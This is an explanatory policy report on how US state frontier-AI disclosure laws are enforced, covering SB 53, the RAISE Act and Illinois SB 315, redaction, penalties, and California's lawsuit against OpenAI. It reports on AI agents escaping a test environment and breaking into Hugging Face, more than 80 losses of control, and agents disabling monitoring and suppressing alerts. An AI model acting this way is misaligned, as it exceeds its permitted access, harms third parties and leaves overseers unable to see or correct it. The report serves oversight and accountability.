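# Enforcing disclosure duties when AI safety tests and compute use are confidential

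## What must AI developers report, and who sees the reports?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on the dangers of those models. A developer must describe in writing how it guards against catastrophe, publish a report with each new model, and notify a state office when something goes badly wrong. The European Union has similar rules. Developers publish some of these documents on their websites and may black out passages. They send others to a government office, which keeps them confidential.

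A disclosure duty is hard to enforce unless somebody can notice a breach. Someone with access to a developer's filings and the test results behind them can usually tell whether the developer met the duty, ignored it or filed a false report. When filings are confidential, people without that access can't tell these cases apart. Enforcement therefore depends first on who receives each document, and then on who may go to court over it.

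Much of the reporting concerns safety evaluations. These test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon, or behaves dangerously, for instance by evading its developer's control.

### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws define their targets by compute, meaning the computing work that goes into training, testing or running a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count is therefore a total, not a speed. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mistakenly defines the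 unit as operations per second.

Engineers usually estimate the compute of a training run like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those used to process a given piece of text. Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Training a model with 10^12 (a trillion) active parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 (17 trillion) tokens thus takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over the state laws' threshold of 10^26.

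The formula covers only the main training run. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, also requires developers to count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model whose main run fell short of 10^26 can therefore cross the threshold afterwards.

A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same two definitions.

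### The four documents

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

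Illinois came last, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties start in January 2028.

All three laws require a safety framework, which is the developer's own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In California, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the security of the trained model against theft, and the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a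 justification, within 30 days. New York's wording is nearly identical but slightly stricter, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, rather than how it "approaches" it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

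"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, so a model that a company uses only in-house never triggers a transparency report. The internal-use risk summary covers that case. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer specifies that other schedule itself in California but needs the state office's agreement in New York. Both laws require a summary of "any" assessment the developer has made, but the section that creates the duty sets no minimum number of assessments, though a developer that made none might well be breaking its own framework.

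Critical safety incidents are the events that a developer must report to the state. California and New York list four:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

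A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same figures.

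California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York give developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a brief from a government-technology vendor, lists the same 24-hour rule for Illinois and gives January 2027 as the start date for incident reporting there.

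These definitions leave out a good deal. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), points out that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. When such an event hurts nobody, the developer must report it only if it amounts to a catastrophic risk come true, or if the model deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. Both conditions require judgement, and the developer is the first to decide whether they are met. If it decides that the event falls outside the definition, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that the developer made this decision.

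### Who receives what

The table sorts the duties by who sees the result. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement. In New York, it covers the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact persons.

| Who sees it | What | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Basic facts in the transparency report | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before release |
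| The public, after redaction | Safety framework | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Yearly update, from January 2028 |
| The public, after redaction | Risk summaries in the transparency report | Before or at release | Before or at release | Required |
| The government only | Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
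| The government only | Internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | At regular intervals |
| The government | Disclosure statement | No such duty | Every two years, or on a material change | From January 2027 |
| Nobody outside the company | Redacted passages | Developer keeps them for five years | Developer keeps them for five years | Not compared here |
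| Nobody outside the company | Full evaluation results; amount of compute | No duty to report | No express duty to report | No such duty in the published summaries |

Legally, the redaction rule also covers the basic facts, but a release date or a list of languages contains little worth hiding.

California and New York both exempt the confidential documents from their public-records laws, which normally let citizens request government papers. California's Office of Emergency Services must also let only staff with a specific need to know see the internal-use summaries. The office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. New York's office may pass on both incident reports and internal-use summaries, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces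 the act.

New York's exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, though a requester could argue that its wording doesn't cover these reports.

### Redaction and the yearly state report

SB 53, whose redaction rule New York copied, lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

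The developer alone decides which redactions are necessary. No official approves them beforehand, and the act does not require the developer to send the state an unredacted copy. The developer must explain its redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

The larger gap is that a transparency report only has to contain summaries. A developer that leaves an awkward test result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so this rule, on its face, does not require it to explain the omission or keep the result. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary could violate that ban if it is selective enough, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. But proving that a summary is misleading requires the omitted results.

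From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not include the internal-use summaries, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, so figures vague enough to protect them will probably reveal little about any one company. The attorney general must produce a similar yearly report on disclosures by employees. New York's version of the incident report starts in 2028 and could be fuller, because the office there may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

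### No law requires the compute figure itself

California and New York use compute to decide which developers are covered, but neither state's law lists it among the things those developers must report. SB 53 specifies the contents of the framework, the transparency report, the incident report and the internal-use summary, and none of them has to include the number of operations. New York's S. 8828 doesn't list it either, but it does require the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could perhaps ask for a compute figure on its form. Morrison Foerster describe the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the other two, and the duties in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a synopsis of the bill, follow the same pattern, so Illinois probably doesn't list compute either.

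The RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, used the cost of compute to define which developers it covered, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The amendments replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold.

Enforcement is difficult because developers calculate their own training compute. If a company puts its largest model at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, it does not have to report to California or show anyone its calculation. To check this figure, an outsider would need the parameter and token counts, which the transparency report does not have to include. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that has miscounted from one that is rightly exempt. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must aim for ones that parties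 other than the developer can verify.

### The reasoning: trust but verify

The design goes back to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much heavier bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any bill but set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". They argued that developers know most about their own systems, so policy should build on that expertise and have them publish what they know. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, they also argued that company claims alone are not enough and called for mechanisms to check safety claims independently. They named protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

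A committee analysis for the California Assembly presented SB 53 as an attempt to carry out those recommendations with a very light touch. The parts that rely on trusting developers survived the legislature better than the parts that call for verification. According to CSIS, California lawmakers added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Only Illinois kept a mandatory outside audit.

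Critics think this severely weakens the scheme. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group adds that SB 53 sets no minimum for a framework's content, so a company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. John Bailey is more favourable in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both can be right, because Bailey's argument is a reason not to dictate what a framework contains, but it leaves open whether anyone checks that the developer follows it.

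Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing a year into SB 53, describe the law as a response to a dilemma, in which a state that acts early may lock in bad rules and one that acts late may face serious harm unprepared. They write that mandatory reporting produces evidence for better rules later and empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The text of SB 53 only modestly supports the point about verification, since it lets officials receive reports, review incidents and sue, but gives them no power to inspect a developer or demand the evaluations behind a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also stress early choices that the statute leaves open, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should triage incident information.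 Several of them have close ties to the subject, including one who has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another who co-led the 2025 report and now works at Anthropic, a frontier developer.

On 18 November 2026, Newsom also recommended state-set baseline standards, wider incident reporting, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had already signed two bills that prepare for this, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations would still need legislation before any developer had to submit to independent testing.

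## Who may enforce the US state laws?

In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general may sue a developer for breaking the reporting duties. None of the three laws gives private persons a right to sue over a breach (a "private right of action"), so a researcher who notices that a required risk assessment is missing can complain to the state but cannot take the developer to court under these laws.

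California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 provides for private suits only by employees whose employer has punished them for speaking up or barred them from doing so. Cities and counties can't make up for these limits, because the act stops them from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

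### What a breach costs

The penalty section of SB 53 is short. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, shows, a large frontier developer is liable if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

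The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion of yearly revenue takes in about $38,000 a minute, so the maximum is worth about 26 minutes' income:

$1,000,000 ÷ ($20,000,000,000 ÷ 525,600 minutes) ≈ 26 minutes

For a company at the $500 million threshold, the fine is about 17.5 hours' income. A state lawsuit could damage a developer's reputation far more than the fine damages its finances, but the fine alone gives a large company little reason to publish a damaging test result.

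The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which the act doesn't specify. A report that leaves out four required risk ratings might count as one violation or four.

Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but do not face the fine, because the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. That section provides only for monetary penalties and does not authorise a court to order a developer to publish a missing report, so an attorney general who wants such an order has to rely on another law.

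New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Hochul's December 2025 deal with lawmakers cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

An attorney general must also learn of a breach before suing over it. California's SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports or internal-use summaries to the attorney general. The only official who can sue may therefore never see the filings, which makes California's law weaker on this point than New York's or Illinois's.

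### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

California's bill was considerably stronger in July 2025, although the attorney general was already its only enforcer. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, describes that version. A second analysis by the committee, from September, lists what the bill's sponsors had given up to meet opponents' concerns.

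| | Earlier versions | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Forbidden | Forbidden unless made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summarised for a state office, in confidence |
| Risk assessments of released models | Results published | Summaries published |
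| Incident reports | Sent to the attorney general | Sent to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable if it caused death or bodily injury |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The other changes probably matter more for enforcement than the tenfold cut in the penalty, because they took away evidence. Under the July bill, an outsider could have read a developer's internal-use assessments and compared them with its framework. Now only a few state employees can make that comparison, and they work from summaries.

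The good-faith exemption also makes a case over a misleading statement harder to prove. Under the July wording, the attorney general had to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. Under the final wording, the case can also depend on what the company's staff knew and whether their belief was reasonable. Showing this requires internal emails and test records, which the developer holds.

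SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than any version of SB 53. It would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies of a developer's safety records and ask a court for injunctions. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it in penalties, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalties would have been at least roughly $10 million and $30 million.

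The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still thought the final version of SB 53 too harsh. They objected that a company might pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The first objection is weak, since the act ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and a court need not impose the maximum for a clerical error. Legislators also had good reason to refuse the correction period. With one, a developer could have left out an awkward result, waited for somebody to notice, and then published it without penalty.

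### Would private suits help?

Philip Goldberg and Josh Hansen argue against private suits in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They say that private lawyers who can profit from enforcing a regulation will look for technical violations that harmed nobody, and that companies will settle because fighting costs more. A state official, by contrast, can choose to give a company acting in good faith a chance to fix the problem.

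Goldberg and Hansen's main evidence comes from other statutes. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets a consumer recover up to $1,500 for each unsolicited call or text, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. A self-described tester of disability access filed more than 600 lawsuits in five years against hotels over their websites, though she did not intend to stay at any of them. Goldberg and Hansen add that state courts offer even less protection against such suits, because the US Constitution's injury requirement applies only to federal courts.

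These examples don't apply well to SB 53. A telephone company may owe a separate payment for each of a million texts, and a small hotel may be unable to afford a lawyer, but SB 53's penalties fall on a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, each of which publishes a few documents a year. Goldberg and Hansen were writing about AI laws in general, and mostly about systems that influence decisions on jobs, insurance and health care. Their worry about technical errors is more relevant to SB 53, since a framework can contain dozens of promises and a private lawyer could sue over any of them.

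*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School commentary published in January 2026, makes the opposite complaint. It criticises SB 53 because injured parties cannot sue under it and must wait for an attorney general who also handles consumer protection, antitrust, environmental law and civil rights. The commentary calls this a bottleneck and says the maximum penalty of $1 million may be trivial for the companies concerned.

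The arithmetic above supports the point about the fine. The point about injured parties is less persuasive, because SB 53 expressly preserves people's rights and remedies under other laws. Someone hurt in an attack using an AI model could still sue under ordinary injury law, though they would have to prove their case. A private right of action would mainly give the public a second enforcer when a developer withholds information and nobody has yet been hurt.

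The effect of a private right to sue would depend heavily on how legislators designed it. Goldberg and Hansen approve of a 1995 reform that required investors in securities cases to identify the misleading statement and show an actual loss. If SB 53 had the same rule, almost nobody could sue over a missing safety report, because people seldom lose money merely by not being told about a risk. Without that rule, lawyers could sue over trivial omissions. Legislators could reduce that danger by letting private plaintiffs seek only publication of the missing document, not damages.

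Even then, plaintiffs would need some sign of a breach before they could file. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects that, without systematic verification, enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The public allegations under the act so far closely fit that description.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Each time, it compared a promise in one of OpenAI's published safety documents with what the company did when it released a model.

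The first allegation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, and had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

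That dispute was about the meaning of a rule OpenAI had written for itself. Only a court could give a binding answer, and only the attorney general could take the question to court. OpenAI could also have avoided a repeat by rewriting the rule, since, as ARI points out, a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

The second allegation, in September 2026, was simpler to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI must assign a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires different safeguards.

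The Midas Project read the system cards for the models OpenAI released afterwards: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the cards mentioned the tiers or had sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, but the framework has no category for loss of control. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

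OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. That reply might cover cybersecurity and weapons, which the older framework also addresses, but it doesn't obviously cover loss of control, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk.

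The system cards also don't show what went wrong, if anything did. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the cards, its transparency reports may lack the summaries that SB 53 requires. Someone would need OpenAI's internal records to find out which happened.

The attorney general has not announced a case under SB 53 over either allegation. Both disputes remain unresolved, and the lack of an announcement doesn't clear OpenAI because the office can investigate without saying so.

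Both allegations depended on gaps that anyone could find by reading published text. The Midas Project could see that the tiers were missing, but not whether OpenAI had carried out the tests it described, whether the results matched the summaries, or whether California had received the required internal-use summaries. If OpenAI had published twelve plausible but invented tiers, the September allegation would probably never have arisen.

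This kind of scrutiny also gives developers a reason to be vague. OpenAI was open to the second accusation because it had made a specific promise that outsiders could check. If it had promised only to "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare its conduct against. Since SB 53 sets no minimum for a framework's content, a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to promise less.

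### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the act. The request followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, but Politico, as cited by Constantin, reported that it fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

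OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models while they are in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

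Some of this would restore what the legislature removed a year earlier. The Hugging Face break-in might well have counted as a reportable loss of control under the July 2025 bill, which included damage to rights in money or property. OpenAI's definition is narrower than the old wording because it covers only security breaches, but broader because it includes conduct that could have caused a breach but did not.

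As Constantin describes it, the proposal would expand what developers must monitor, but it would not change who may enforce the act, the size of the penalty or the state's ability to check a developer's claims. If a developer failed to notice or record an incident during training, outsiders would still have no published text that could reveal the omission.

By mid-November 2026, California's attorney general had not publicly sought a penalty under SB 53. On 16 November, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but his claims were for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

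## What happens when a company withholds records from an attorney general?

California's lawsuit *People v. OpenAI* is the main public test so far of whether a state can get safety records from a reluctant AI developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court in November. The case arose from a July attack in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face told it.

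### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a demand for records or testimony that an official can issue before any lawsuit. He made the subpoena public the next day, according to *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026). His inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office, IBTimes UK reports, but Bonta sued less than seven weeks later.

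In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The office also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms.

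According to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report on the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, the state learned through its investigation of more than 50 that the public had not heard about. But officials can't determine from a count alone which systems the agents reached or what OpenAI did about it.

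OpenAI denies stonewalling, though no court has tested either side's account. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Pusateri said that OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Outside investigators, including the testing organisation METR, had examined the July attack.

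Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can brief officials repeatedly and still withhold its documents. In a briefing, the company chooses what to disclose. Internal logs and messages would let investigators check whether it left anything out, and external communications don't include what OpenAI's staff told one another.

The figure of 80 counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out. But Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which is a stronger claim than the one in the complaint. An agent opening a forbidden website and one breaking into a hospital's computers might both count as losses of control, so only the withheld details would show how many of the 80 were serious.

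### How a state enforces a subpoena

Under sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code, the attorney general can subpoena a company's records during an investigation without first proving that anyone broke the law. If the company refuses, the attorney general has to petition a superior court, which orders the company to explain its refusal and, if the subpoena is valid, to comply. The company is not automatically fined for ignoring the subpoena, and it risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court.

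A company can do better by answering a subpoena partially than by refusing. The state's lawyers can easily show a judge that a company has sent nothing. If the company has sent a few dozen redacted documents, the lawyers have to work out what is missing and argue over each category. There is no public sign that Bonta petitioned a court to enforce his subpoenas before he sued.

California courts give investigators broad power to demand records. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's Supreme Court held that an agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must be reasonably definite, and the records must be reasonably relevant. A company can object that a subpoena fails this test or would be unduly burdensome to answer. It can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

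The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), another demand to OpenAI over the July attack, shows how broad these requests can be. Alabama asked for all documents about the attack and about any other case in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer system. It also asked for the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* observes that OpenAI could object to the scope of the 16 requests because none of them mentions Alabama's residents or consumers. The Next Web also found no stated penalty for missing the 14 September deadline.

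Alabama's instructions are stricter than SB 53 about withheld material. OpenAI may black out legally privileged passages, but it must list every document it withholds or redacts in a privilege log, with the date, author, recipients, subject and reason. The state can then challenge a particular omission without having read the document. SB 53 does not require a developer to keep such a list of the test results it leaves out of its summaries.

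Employees can also tell investigators which documents exist. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

However, a subpoena cannot recover a record that nobody made. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents did this during an incident, OpenAI's logs may be incomplete. The company might then be unable to give the state a full list even if it tried, though Bonta could use the gap as evidence that its monitoring was inadequate.

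### Why trade secrets seldom justify a refusal

Records of safety tests can contain trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models or builds its test environments. Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

The Court of Appeal explained how judges should apply this rule in *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a case about a tyre failure. The company must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show that it needs the secret to prove its case. If the other side shows this, the company can still try to show that a protective order would not keep the secret safe enough. The tyre maker won because the plaintiffs had not shown that they needed its rubber formulas.

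An AI developer might similarly be able to keep its training recipe from a state investigating a failed test environment. It would have a much weaker case for withholding records of the test itself, since the investigation is about those records.

A protective order is a court order that limits who may read a document and how they may use it. For example, a judge might let only the state's lawyers and a few named experts see OpenAI's test logs, and only for use in the case. This answers most trade-secret objections, because the usual danger is that a competitor will learn the secret, and the attorney general is not a competitor. The same restrictions can protect details of security flaws that a criminal could exploit.

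California gives companies some protection even before a judge is involved. Section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a crime for officials to divulge confidential business information obtained through an investigative subpoena, except in limited settings such as court testimony. A developer can therefore seldom justify refusing to produce any records by arguing that the state would leak its secrets. But the same rules also stop officials from publishing the records.

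### Using a consumer law instead of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's opening allegations don't mention SB 53, and neither does IBTimes UK's account of the two claims.

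Bonta could still rely on SB 53 without making it a separate claim, because courts let plaintiffs use breaches of most other laws as proof of an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Two of his opening allegations resemble breaches of SB 53: that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

Bonta had practical reasons to use the older laws. Under SB 53, he might have had to argue over whether the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident, which the act defines narrowly. Under the older laws, he can argue that OpenAI tested its models unsafely and gave misleading assurances about it, without relying on that definition. The older laws also let a judge order changes, unlike SB 53's penalty section. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants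 OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. He is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The penalties are hard to predict. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers, and courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. A court that counted any misleading messages to OpenAI's customers this way could impose a far larger penalty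 than SB 53 is likely to produce.

If the case succeeds without SB 53, attorneys general will have a way to investigate developers that doesn't depend on an AI disclosure law. They could use it in states that have never passed one. They could also use it to demand the evaluations behind a summary, which SB 53 does not let them do.

The older laws are poorly suited to enforcing routine reporting, though. Under SB 53, the attorney general can win by showing that a large developer failed to send a required document, but under the older laws he has to show why the omission was unlawful, unfair or misleading, or how the underlying conduct endangered the public. He would probably bring such a case only after something had visibly gone wrong. Winning it would also leave the disputed parts of SB 53 unsettled, including how specific a safety framework must be and how a court should count missing risk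 ratings.

Bonta may also have leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over other developers. When he cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarising a Politico report. These included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

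### What the public will learn from the case

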